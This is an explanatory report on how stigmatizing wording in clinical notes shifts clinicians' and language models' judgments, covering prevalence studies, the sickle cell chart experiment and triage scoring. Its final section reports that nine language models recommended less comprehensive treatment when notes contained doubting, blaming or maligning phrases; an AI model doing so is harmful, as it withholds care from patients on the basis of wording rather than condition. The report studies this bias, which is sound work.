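# How the wording of clinical notes shifts AI risk assessments and triage

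## What is the wording of a note, and how does it reach an AI system?

A clinical note is the free text that a clinician writes about a patient in the electronic health record, the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. It usually covers why the patient came, what they reported, what the examination and tests showed, and what the clinician plans to do. Two clinicians can word the same facts differently. For example, one may write that a man "has" severe pain and another that he "insists" he has it, while both record the same pulse and diagnosis.

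For a long time, only people read these notes. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and respond in text, now process them too. Hospitals use or test these models to summarize records, draft replies to patients, suggest treatment and assess who needs care first. If rewording a note changes a model's answer when the patient's condition is the same, the writer's choice of words can affect the patient's care.

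### Who writes notes, and who reads them again

Physicians, nurses, therapists and social workers write notes, mostly for each other. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, describe the record as the primary means of communication between clinicians. They studied admission notes, which a clinician writes when a patient enters the hospital, because other staff read them often and are likely to form a view of the patient from them. Patients also read notes. A US law in effect since April 2021 requires clinicians to offer access, and about 60% of patients offered it have looked at their record at least once.

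A hospitalized patient gets a new progress note at least daily. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* lists the headings in one hospital's note template, including interval history, physical exam, labs, imaging, and assessment and plan. Software can fill in the lab values, but the history and assessment require sentences, many of which clinicians copy.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured how much of the text in clinical notes repeats earlier notes. They took all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced from 2015 to 2020 and marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in a note on the same patient. Of all the text, 50.1% was duplicate, and 45.9% of the duplicate text came from a different author. Shared templates may explain some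 of that overlap, but the method also misses anything a clinician paraphrased. The researchers attribute the copying to the software rather than to laziness, because each encounter requires a separate document and copying is the main way to keep older information in view.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* that the copied share of residents' notes in an Oregon intensive care unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. They also checked 173 of those notes by hand. Every one contained copied text, 46% contained text from another author, and 86% had at least one error in the copied part.

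Neither team looked specifically for judgmental phrases, but these can be copied like any other text. If one doctor writes "noncompliant" on Monday, the word can appear in Thursday's note under another doctor's name. Timing is also a problem for software. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical care, gives the example of an algorithm that reads a note at 16:00 and gets an assessment from 09:00. A model given a week of notes may receive the same phrase four times and, unless the system also indicates which text was copied, may treat it as four separate observations.

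### Three registers, and three ways to stigmatize

Register here means the style in which someone describes a case. In the neutral clinical register, the writer uses medical terms and reports the patient's account without comment. In the stigmatizing register, the writer casts doubt on, blames, or demeans the patient. The lay register is the patient's everyday language, as in a portal message or a phone call.

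Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, an experiment on nine LLMs, sort stigmatizing language into doubt, blame and maligning. Doubt questions the patient's credibility. Blame faults the patient for missed treatment or a bad outcome and leaves out the obstacles. Maligning degrades or stereotypes. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, paired stigmatizing phrases with neutral ones:

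| Type | Stigmatizing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Doubt | "poor effort with range of motion testing" | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" |
| Blame | "intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of 'trouble'" reaching the pharmacy | "not been able to consistently take his diuretics due to difficulties" reaching the pharmacy |
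| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Maligning | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year", typically needing opioids in the emergency department (ED) |
| Maligning | "has decided he has fibromyalgia" after a Google search | "believes he may have fibromyalgia" after doing his own research |

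Some of these pairs differ only in wording. The pain score is 10 whether the man "has" 10/10 pain or is "insisting" on it. Other pairs also change a fact. "Sometimes" becomes "frequently", and the number of pain crises per year is left out. In the full sickle cell case, the stigmatizing version includes the patient cussing at a nurse, which the neutral version omits. Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and lab results identical between versions, but the swearing is information about the patient's behavior, so a model that responds to it is not responding to wording alone.

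Older classifications only partly match this one. In *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes from an internal medicine clinic and found five categories of negative language. Questioning credibility corresponds to doubt, and disapproval is close to blame. Stereotyping and the "difficult patient" both fall under maligning. The fifth category, language that stresses the physician's authority ("I have instructed him to"), has no counterpart in the newer scheme.

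Park and colleagues also found six positive categories, one of which is giving the patient's reason for not following advice, as in "She has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated." By that standard, several of the neutral phrases in the table lean positive, and the neutral fibromyalgia case even calls the patient "understandably frustrated". The two versions therefore probably differ somewhat more than truly neutral and negative wording would.

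Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing terms in 2.5% of admission notes. They group such terms under labeling, blame and danger, with no separate category for doubt, though their word list includes "malingering" and "drug seeking." This report would count labels such as "substance abuser" and danger words such as "combative" as maligning.

The register of a phrase depends on its context as well as its vocabulary. Physicians in the clinic that Park and colleagues studied quoted patients as saying that a lesion "busted open" or that a bandage got "a li'l wet". These words are simply lay language in a patient's own message, but quoting them in a physician's note can make the patient seem uneducated or unreliable.

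### One case, told three times

The following patient is invented. Bold type marks wording that departs from the neutral version. The neutral clinical version reads:

> 41-year-old man with right flank pain radiating to the groin for 6 hours. He rates the pain 8/10. He has vomited twice. Ibuprofen 400 mg did not relieve the pain. He has not taken his lisinopril for one week. He asks for pain medication. Heart rate 96, respiratory rate 18, oxygen saturation 97%, blood pressure 142/88, temperature 37.1 °C.

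In the stigmatizing register:

> 41-year-old man **who claims to have** right flank pain radiating to the groin for 6 hours. He **insists** the pain **is an** 8/10. He **says he** has vomited twice. Ibuprofen 400 mg **supposedly** did not relieve the pain. He has **been noncompliant with** his lisinopril for one week. He **is demanding** pain medication. Heart rate 96, respiratory rate 18, oxygen saturation 97%, blood pressure 142/88, temperature 37.1 °C.

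And in the patient's words, with the nurse's measurements attached:

> **I'm a** 41-year-old man. **My right side hurts, between the ribs and the hip, and it goes down into my groin. It's been** 6 hours. **I'd call it** 8 **out of** 10. **I've thrown up** twice. **I took** 400 mg **of** ibuprofen **and it didn't help. I haven't** taken **my** lisinopril for **a** week. **Can I have something for the pain?** Heart rate 96, respiratory rate 18, oxygen saturation 97%, blood pressure 142/88, temperature 37.1 °C.

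"Claims", "insists", "says" and "supposedly" express doubt. "Noncompliant" blames the patient for missing a week of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while the neutral sentence reports the same missed week without judging him. "Demanding" maligns him, but it is the least clear-cut substitution because a reader could take it as a report of how he behaved. The lay version contains no judgment, but it differs from the neutral one in nearly every word, and a reader has to translate "between the ribs and the hip" back into "flank".

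### Triage, and why this patient is a close call

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and who is seen first. Most US emergency departments do it with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share of departments at 94%; other researchers give a more cautious "over 70%". A nurse works through four decision points in order:

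- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, level 1.
- B. Is this a high-risk situation, is the patient newly confused or lethargic, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C. How many types of resource will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Lab tests count as one type however many the doctor orders, and a scan counts as another. Oral medication and crutches do not count.
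- D. Are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult the limits are a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If one is out of range, the nurse reconsiders the level.

The man with flank pain needs no lifesaving intervention, and his vital signs are all within the limits. His level depends largely on whether 8/10 counts as severe pain at point B. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to judge severe pain by the patient's report, "corroborated with clinical observation". A nurse who accepts the 8 can assign level 2, while one who discounts it goes on to point C, expects lab tests, a scan and an injection, and arrives at level 3. The nurse can also look at the man, but a model that receives only the text has only the note's wording, which differs between the three versions.

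Undertriage, rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, delays care for people who are seriously ill. Overtriage, rating a patient as more urgent than warranted, uses beds and staff that others need. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often nurses make each error by comparing the assigned level with what happened later in the visit. For instance, a level 3 patient who later needed a lifesaving intervention counted as undertriaged. Across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, the estimated rates were 3.3% for undertriage and 28.9% for overtriage. Agreement with nurses is therefore not enough to show that a model triages correctly.

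### Where models read this text

The wording of a note reaches an AI system most directly when the system ranks emergency patients. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gave models roughly what a triage nurse has: vital signs, a pain score and a free-text complaint. This use is still mostly experimental. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage. In the four they could pool, AI-assisted triage would rank a patient who became critically ill above one who did not about 87 times in 100. They still call for prospective trials at several hospitals, and for checks on equity, before routine use. A few departments already use AI in triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes one implementation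 in which nurses with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care.

AI use is further along with patient messages, which are written in lay language. The clearest case of routine use is the drafting assistant inside the record system, which writes first replies for clinicians to review (HIT Consultant, 2026). Phone lines are starting to use AI too. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) describes a voice agent that is moving from a pilot to all eight of the center's North Carolina locations. In the pilot, it cut the share of calls that went straight to a triage nurse by nearly two-thirds. Britain's National Health Service aims to have national AI triage by April 2028, according to *NHS AI Triage Deployment Will Affect Millions* (Pkhakadze, 2026). *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*,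 a review from October 2026, gives undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage rates from 8% to 29% for such tools.

It is harder to tell how established summaries and decision support are. A summary condenses a long record for the next clinician, so a stigmatizing phrase in the record can be repeated in the summary or influence how the rest of it is written. In decision support, a model reads the note and recommends a test or a treatment. Huang and colleagues describe both as entering clinical work rapidly but still under evaluation, which is plausible because hospitals adopt such tools one at a time. Summaries are closer to everyday use, and treatment advice from an LLM is better regarded as experimental. Referral sorting, where a model reads a doctor's referral letter and decides how soon a specialist should see the patient, is also experimental and has the least public documentation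 of all these uses.

Overall, US hospitals are adopting AI quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% used some kind of AI in 2025, and that more used generative AI than the older predictive models.

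### The paired-wording test

To test whether wording affects a reader's judgment, researchers write a short patient case, or vignette, in two versions that differ only in wording, and give both to the same clinician or model. The difference between the answers is the wording effect. Huang and colleagues, for example, had clinical experts write a neutral vignette for each of four conditions, then swapped in up to 21 stigmatizing words, phrases or sentences, seven of each type. The model chose among four treatment options worth 0, 50, 50 or 100 points, with more points for more comprehensive care. If it picks the 100-point option for the neutral version and a 50-point option for the stigmatizing one, the wording effect is 50 − 100 = −50 points. Because one pair is weak evidence, they repeated every version with 128 combinations of name, age, sex and other personal details. Lee and colleagues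 used the same method to test the effect of a patient's stated sex and race, changing only those details in the triage record. If one version of a vignette also adds a fact, such as the outburst at the nurse, the test measures the combined effect of the fact and the wording, and repeating it can't separate the two.

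## Does stigmatizing wording change how clinicians treat patients?

Researchers ran paired-wording tests on medical students and doctors years before anyone ran them on language models. How much the results matter in practice depends partly on how often real notes contain stigmatizing language. Published estimates range from under 1% to 71% of notes, mostly because research teams count different things.

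### How often it appears, and in whose notes

Himmelstein and colleagues arrived at the 2.5% rate by searching every admission note from a large Massachusetts teaching hospital in 2018 (48,651 notes on 29,783 patients) for terms that professional guidelines and earlier papers list as stigmatizing. They also used condition-specific lists for three conditions. They found language stigmatizing diabetes in 6.9% of notes on patients with diabetes. The equivalent figures were 3.4% for substance use disorder and 0.7% for chronic pain.

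Notes on Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely than notes on White patients to contain a listed term, or about 27% more likely in relative terms. The gap was wider for diabetes (2.1 points), substance use disorder (2.2) and chronic pain (1.0). Differences between individual clinicians accounted for almost none of the variation, so a handful of biased writers can't explain the gap. Notes on sicker patients were also more likely to contain a stigmatizing term, by 1.2 percentage points for each extra point on a diabetes severity index.

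The racial gap appears in children's notes too. In *Use of Stigmatizing Language in Pediatric Clinician Notes*, Dadwani, Wesevich and colleagues searched 79,475 notes from one academic medical center for eleven terms, which they had first checked in context. They found at least one in 6.2% of notes. After adjustment for other patient characteristics, the odds were 35% higher for Black children than for White children. The gap grew with age, from half a percentage point at age 1 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) to 3 points at age 16. This may be partly because clinicians are unlikely to blame a one-year-old for missing medication.

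In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) looked only at expressions of doubt, but in 13 million notes written between 2016 and 2023 at five hospitals and their clinics in the mid-Atlantic United States. The team trained a classifier on hand-labeled excerpts so that it would consider context rather than count every keyword match. For example, "He insists he has stopped drinking" counts as doubt, but a patient insisting on seeing a cardiologist does not.

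Only 0.82% of the notes undermined the patient's credibility. Some cast doubt on the patient's honesty, with words such as "claims" or "malingering". Others cast doubt on the patient's competence by using the term "poor historian", meaning someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness. The published counts work out to about 1.1% of notes on Black patients and 0.7% of notes on White patients. After adjustment for age, insurance, diagnoses, department and other factors, the odds of such wording were 29% higher for Black patients. The odds were 50% higher for doubts about competence and 16% higher for doubts about honesty. Notes on Asian patients contained less doubt than notes on White patients and more often described the patient as a good historian, while notes on Hispanic patients contained about as much doubt overall as notes on White patients. Terms for drug seeking, however,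 were less common in notes on Black patients than in notes on everyone else.

The racial pattern also varies between settings. Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospital system for nine harsh terms, including "combative", "belligerent" and "difficult patient". At least one term appeared in the records of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. White patients still had raised odds after adjustment for illness, homelessness and other factors. This doesn't contradict Beach and colleagues, since the New York list consists mostly of maligning terms and has none that express doubt. Differences by circumstance were much larger than those by race. The terms appeared in the records of 15.9% of patients who had experienced homelessness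 and 15.3% of those with an alcohol or substance use disorder, compared with 3.1% of patients overall.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The 71% comes from *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals. The study counted any phrase that doesn't commit the writer to what the patient said. "Reports" and "denies" each appeared in about 42% of notes, and "claims" appeared in 0.27%. But "denies chest pain" is the standard way to record that a patient has no chest pain, and few readers would take it as an accusation, so the 71% is a poor measure of how often clinicians express disbelief. Even so, the odds of such phrases were 21% higher in notes on Black patients than in notes on White patients, a difference that medical convention doesn't explain.

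Estimates above 40% can also depend on a single word. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites rates of stigmatizing language from 42.8% to 59.1%, depending on the type of note. Those rates come from more than 500,000 notes, all about patients with substance use disorder, according to *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, a summary by CHCS, a US health policy organization. Himmelstein and colleagues found a rate of 3.4% for the same kind of patient.

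The word "abuse", which used to be part of the official name of the diagnosis, probably explains the difference. Himmelstein and colleagues list 3,478 uses of it in their 6,197 notes on patients with substance use disorder, yet they classify only 209 of those notes as stigmatizing, so their rate must leave out most uses of the word. In *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes*, a review of 221 hospital stays, most of the stigmatizing language was the word "abuse". Counting it can raise the estimated share of stigmatizing notes on these patients from a few percent to about half.

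Some figures count patients instead of notes. *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language* reports such language in about 1 in 10 notes but for nearly 40% of patients, because a patient is counted if even one of their notes contains it. The 49.3% in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* is also a share of patients. Other figures use a wider definition. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* reports stigmatizing language in 43% of notes, but that figure includes misgendering, and nearly half the notes in the sample were about gender-expansive patients.

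Gogia and colleagues found their nine terms in 1.0% of inpatient notes and 0.9% of emergency notes, but in only 0.1% of outpatient notes.

Open hostility and explicit disbelief seem to be rare, appearing in roughly one note in a hundred, but milder labels such as "substance abuse" are routine in notes about the patients they describe. An AI system will encounter both more often in emergency or inpatient notes than in clinic notes.

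### The sickle cell experiment

Much of the research on how readers react to stigmatizing wording builds on a randomized experiment published in 2018. In it, 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialty training) at a large urban academic medical center each read one of two versions of an invented patient's chart. The patient was a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department with a vaso-occlusive crisis, in which misshapen red blood cells block small vessels and cause severe pain.

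The researchers assembled the stigmatizing version from phrases in real records at the same center and wrote the neutral version to match. The two differ in about 20 places. For example, the stigmatizing version says the man "refuses" his oxygen mask, while the neutral version says he is "not tolerating" it and replaces "narcotic" with "opioid". Several of the sickle cell phrases that Huang and colleagues later gave to language models also appear in this chart, including the description of his pain as "still a 10".

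All participants rated their attitude toward the patient on seven items, for a total between 7 and 35, with higher scores being more positive. The residents also made two treatment decisions. After reading the admitting physician's part of the chart, they chose a first drug: ketorolac, which is not an opioid, or one of three opioid doses. Then they read a nurse's entry from an hour later and chose what to do next:

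- switch him to oral medication and discharge him
- repeat the intravenous dose
- increase the intravenous dose
- tell him it is too early for more opioids and offer ketorolac

The researchers combined the two answers into a score from 2 to 7, where a higher score means more intensive pain treatment.

| Measure | Stigmatizing chart | Neutral chart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, all participants (7–35) | 20.3 | 25.1 | −4.8 |
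| Attitude, medical students | 21.6 | 26.6 | −5.0 |
| Attitude, residents | 18.7 | 23.0 | −4.3 |
| Pain treatment, residents only (2–7) | 4.7 | 5.3 | −0.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). These figures reflect the researchers' October 2018 correction to the abstract, which originally gave pain scores of 5.56 and 6.22.

The attitude difference is about 17% of the scale's range and the treatment difference about 12%. The 0.6-point treatment difference is equivalent to six in ten residents each choosing treatment one step less intensive on one of the two questions. That is a modest shift for any one resident, but the man's pain was the same in both charts.

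Residents had more negative attitudes than students whichever chart they read (an average score of 20.8 against 24.2, where lower is more negative), and attitudes worsened by about one point with each year of training. The researchers suspect that trainees absorb negative attitudes from senior colleagues. But the chart affected both groups similarly, so the residents' greater experience did little to protect them.

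Many readers of the stigmatizing chart noticed its negative tone. When the researchers asked about the admitting physician's attitude toward the patient, 88% of those with the neutral chart judged it neutral or positive, compared with 45% of those with the stigmatizing chart. Readers who sensed a negative attitude could point to nearly all of the altered passages. But they had already rated the patient by then, so this doesn't show whether an earlier warning would have changed their ratings.

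The experiment tests wording together with unflattering facts. The two charts are medically identical in a narrow sense, as the researchers say, but only the stigmatizing one mentions that the man had been hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's, and that his girlfriend had her shoes on the bed and asked for a bus token. These details don't bear on how much pain he is in, so they can't justify weaker treatment. "Narcotic dependent" could be clinically relevant, but a patient who is used to opioids generally needs a larger dose for the same relief. The weaker treatment therefore looks like an error even if wording alone didn't cause it.

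### Other experiments on trainees and clinicians

*Transmission of Bias in the Medical Record* tested a stigmatizing vignette on 75 residents in physical medicine and rehabilitation. Those who read it scored 4.8 points lower on a scale of attitudes toward the patient than those who read the neutral version. The two groups' attitudes toward disability in general did not differ. The language seems to have affected residents' views of this patient but not their broader views, at least over the few minutes such a survey takes.

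A larger trial, *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), randomized 366 students at three Chicago-area medical schools to read a stigmatizing or neutral description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. The students then answered two multiple-choice questions about treatment. Those who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment on average (p = 0.027), but the effect was small. The wording explained 1.3% of the variation in answers (η² = 0.013), or a gap of roughly 0.23 standard deviations between the groups.

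The amount of teaching students had received on addiction explained 3.3% of the variation, more than twice as much as the language did. Sheth and colleagues suggest that better teaching could offset the effect of the language. This is possible, but they didn't assign the teaching at random, and students who seek out more of it may differ in other ways. Students who had received more teaching also didn't have better attitudes toward these patients. If teaching helps, it may be by making the right treatment more familiar, so that students' impressions of the patient influence the choice less.

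The earliest experiments changed just one label, describing a person either as a "substance abuser" or as having a substance use disorder. According to *When Words Shape Care*, a training module for medical students, mental health professionals who saw "substance abuser" were more likely to make character-based judgments and recommend punitive measures. Several later papers, including the one by Park and colleagues, describe these participants as physicians, which makes the finding sound closer to ordinary hospital care than it is. Still, the change of label is the cleanest wording change in any of the experiments, since both labels refer to the same condition.

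Other tests of small wording changes have found little effect. *Adapting the Opening Minds Stigma Scale for Healthcare Providers* compared four versions of a stigma questionnaire that used different terms for opioid problems. Average scores were similar, ranging from 35.5 to 38.7, and the version using "opioid use disorder", the term that style guides prefer, showed the most stigma. This evidence is only indirect, because people answering general questions about a condition may react differently from people reading about one patient.

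A survey at an osteopathic medical school was closer in design to the sickle cell study. Its 87 students read cases of depression and schizophrenia written in either stigmatizing or person-centered language. They then rated how severe the condition was, whether they trusted the patient's account, whether they would recommend hospitalization and how comfortable they would feel. The combined score did not differ significantly between the two wordings for depression (p = 0.73) or schizophrenia (p = 0.29).

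This null result is weak evidence, however. The sample was small, and students assigned themselves to a version by reporting the result of a coin flip, with suspiciously many reporting heads. The score also counts greater willingness to hospitalize as more stigma, although it could equally reflect more concern for the patient. But the two versions differed only in individual words and phrases, far less than the two sickle cell charts did. Perhaps a few loaded words have little effect on readers and a chart full of them has a large one. No experiment so far has varied the number of such words.

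Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, studied spoken handoffs, the short briefings that one shift gives the next. They recorded biased handoffs based on real ones about Black patients, along with neutral rewrites. Each biased version contained one type of bias: stereotype (close to maligning), blame or doubt. The 169 participants, who were residents and students, each heard up to three handoffs about different patients, with the biased or neutral version of each chosen at random. After every handoff, participants answered a factual question and rated their attitude toward the patient or family.

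| Type of bias | Correct recall, biased vs. neutral | Attitude, adult patient (9–45) | Attitude, child patient (8–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 89% vs. 91% | 24.9 vs. 29.0 | 21.0 vs. 25.1 |
| Blame | 77% vs. 93% | 26.9 vs. 28.5 | 23.5 vs. 25.1 |
| Doubt | 98% vs. 93% | 25.9 vs. 28.2 | 25.3 vs. 25.4 |
| All | 88% vs. 92% | 25.9 vs. 28.5 | 23.1 vs. 25.2 |

Attitudes were more negative after the biased version in five of the six cases. The exception was a 14-year-old boy with chest tightness whom the speaker called anxious. Stereotypes had the largest effect, but each type of bias appeared in only one adult case and one child case, so the cases themselves could explain the difference.

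The recall results are harder to interpret. Only blame made a significant difference, and in the adult case listeners may have forgotten the answer because the biased version stated it less clearly, not because of the blame. They had to remember that the patient, a woman with diabetes, could eat once her blood glucose fell below 300. In the neutral version, the speaker says to lift the order against food and order her a diet. In the biased version, the speaker says, "You can let her eat if she's bugging you."

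The biased and neutral handoffs also differ in information, not only in wording. In the adult doubt case, a man reports severe pain from his bunions. The biased speaker adds that tapping the bunion doesn't hurt when the man is looking away. The neutral version leaves out this examination finding. A listener who took the pain less seriously after hearing it would be responding partly to evidence.

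Wesevich and colleagues also asked listeners to write down three takeaways from each handoff. After a biased handoff, 53% of responses included a biased or subjective remark, compared with 14% after a neutral one. Listeners who wrote down such a remark answered the factual question correctly 85% of the time, compared with 93% for the others. This fits the idea that such remarks take up attention the listener needs for the plan. But the biased recordings were also more colloquial and an average of 16 seconds longer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

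### From invented patients to real care

Apart from the early experiments on "substance abuser", nearly all of this evidence comes from students and residents. Residents are a reasonable group to study because they write many of the notes and orders in teaching hospitals. But the experiments don't include the senior physician who usually supervises them and can overrule an inadequate pain treatment plan. About 54% of the people invited to the sickle cell experiment took part, compared with only 23% of those invited to the handoff study.

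The participants were also choosing from fixed lists of options for hypothetical patients. In a real emergency department, a resident who reads that a man is "insisting" he is in pain then sees the man in person. This could weaken the chart's effect by giving the resident better evidence, or strengthen it if the resident arrives expecting a difficult patient and treats him as one. The sickle cell chart also put about 20 changes into one document, which its designers acknowledge may produce a stronger effect than a typical note would.

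The experiments measured attitudes, choice of treatment and recall, which limits their relevance to AI triage. None had clinicians assign a triage level, and only the psychiatric survey asked how severe the condition was. The results support the claim that stigmatizing charts can make trainees like a patient less and treat pain or withdrawal less well. It is reasonable to guess that such charts also lead nurses to undertriage, but the experiments did not test this.

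Studies of real care don't rely on invented patients. *Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Brooks et al., 2024) examined 2,347 admissions at 29 hospitals in which the patient died or went to intensive care. Reviewers checked each record for diagnostic failures and stigmatizing language, and found such language in 5.1% of cases. In those cases, the odds of a delay in care at presentation were 1.9 times as high as in the others (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.9). The odds of a failure in communication with patients or caregivers were 3.8 times as high, but this estimate is imprecise (interval 1.2 to 12.0).

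In the review of 221 opioid-related hospital stays, by contrast, patients with and without stigmatizing language in their records did not differ significantly in how often they started medication for addiction, left against medical advice or returned within 30 days, or in what their care cost. The sample was small enough that the review could have missed a moderate effect, and the hospital had a strong addiction service, which may have made treatment less dependent on any one physician's views. Most of the stigmatizing language was the word "abuse", so the result is only weak evidence about harsher notes.

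Neither study can isolate the effect of the words. Patients described in stigmatizing language are often sicker, as Himmelstein and colleagues found among patients with diabetes, and sicker patients have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Some of the language also describes real events. If a patient refuses a test, the note may say "refused" and the diagnosis may come late because nobody did the test. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses removes only part of this confounding, since the record rarely captures how a conversation went.

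Timing is another difficulty, because a delay at presentation can happen before anyone has written the note that supposedly caused it. The clinician who writes a hostile note is also often the one treating the patient, so the same attitude could produce both the wording and the poor care. Park and colleagues cite a national survey of 655 emergency physicians in which those who called people with sickle cell disease "sicklers" tended to view them more negatively, and physicians with more negative views followed pain treatment guidelines less closely. Teaching such physicians to write "patient with sickle cell disease" might not improve how they treat pain.

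*Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* treats stigmatizing language as a possible marker of wider bias and as one of several ways that bias might harm patients. Its authors still want clinicians to stop using it, but accept that removing the words may not remove the bias behind them.

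## Do language models recommend less care when a note is stigmatizing?

In the most direct test so far, Huang and colleagues gave nine language models notes on four invented patients. All nine shifted toward less comprehensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. Residents in the 2018 sickle cell experiment shifted in the same direction. It is harder to say how large the effect would be in a hospital, or how much of it comes from the wording itself, since some of the facts changed too.

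In one respect, models are easier to test than people. A resident who has read a stigmatizing chart can't set it aside when reading a neutral one, so each participant in the 2018 study saw only one version and the researchers had to compare two groups. A model that starts each query afresh has no memory of its last answer, so researchers can give it both versions and repeat the comparison thousands of times.

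### How the experiment worked

The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and versions of Gemini 3 and Llama 4. Their developers released them between April 2025 and March 2026, and Huang and colleagues published the results in May 2026.

Each prompt told the model that it was a clinician and gave it a note on one of four patients. In the published examples, all four are 48-year-old men:

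- Sickle cell disease: a man who uses a wheelchair comes to the emergency department with 10/10 pain in his arms and legs. His opioids at home have not helped.
- Obesity: a man with diabetes and a body mass index of 40 has had knee pain for three months. He wants an MRI scan and an orthopedics consultation.
- Cirrhosis: a man with alcohol-related liver disease has badly swollen legs. He wants hospital treatment to remove the fluid and a referral for transplant evaluation.
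- Fibromyalgia: a man with widespread pain and no diagnosis wants lighter duties at work and a prescription for pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain.

The team inserted one, four or seven stigmatizing phrases into the neutral note, either all of one type or a mixture. Each model answered 1,920 queries per condition, 15 for each of 128 patient identities. The total across nine models and four conditions was 69,120 queries.

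To see how the treatment score works, with its four options worth 0, 50, 50 and 100 points, suppose that a model answers once for each identity. The counts in this table are invented:

| Note | Answers worth 100 | Answers worth 50 | Answers worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64 | 64 | 0 | 75 |
| Stigmatizing, model A | 32 | 64 | 32 | 50 |
| Stigmatizing, model B | 0 | 128 | 0 | 50 |

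The neutral average is (64 × 100 + 64 × 50) / 128 = 75. With the stigmatizing note, model A averages (32 × 100 + 64 × 50 + 32 × 0) / 128 = 50, so its wording effect is 50 − 75 = −25 points.

If model B answers the neutral notes the same way as model A, its wording effect is also −25. But with stigmatizing notes, model A recommends the least care for a quarter of patients, while model B never recommends the least or the most. The average doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't change when a model switches between the two 50-point options, even if a physician would consider one of them clearly worse.

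### What the models recommended

A single stigmatizing insertion significantly lowered treatment scores, and scores fell further with four insertions and further still with seven. This is the first evidence that a few loaded words can be enough to have this effect, at least in models. The experiments on clinicians had left that question open.

The single insertion is the more realistic test, since explicit doubt is rare in real notes and seven such phrases in one note must be much rarer. The steady decline is mainly evidence that the models were responding to the insertions, because random variation would not lower the score at each step. It doesn't show that they were responding to tone, since a note with more insertions can also contain more changed facts.

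The pattern for treatment differed from the pattern for attitudes, which the team measured with a separate questionnaire:

| | Treatment score | Attitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of language with the largest effect | Doubt | Blame, closely followed by maligning |
| Condition with the largest fall | Fibromyalgia, then obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease | Sickle cell disease, with the other three about equal |
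| Models that fell most | Qwen and DeepSeek | Gemini |
| Model that fell least | GLM | Claude |

It makes sense that doubt would influence treatment most, since three of the four patients mainly complain of pain, and a clinician who doesn't believe the pain has less reason to treat it. Blame is mostly about the patient's behavior, which has more effect on whether the reader likes him.

Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the large effect in fibromyalgia. No blood test or scan confirms the condition, so a model that gives less weight to the patient's account has little other evidence to use. They suggest that standard protocols for treating pain may have limited the effect in sickle cell disease. Both explanations are plausible, but each is based on a single patient, and the notes differ in many ways besides the diagnosis.

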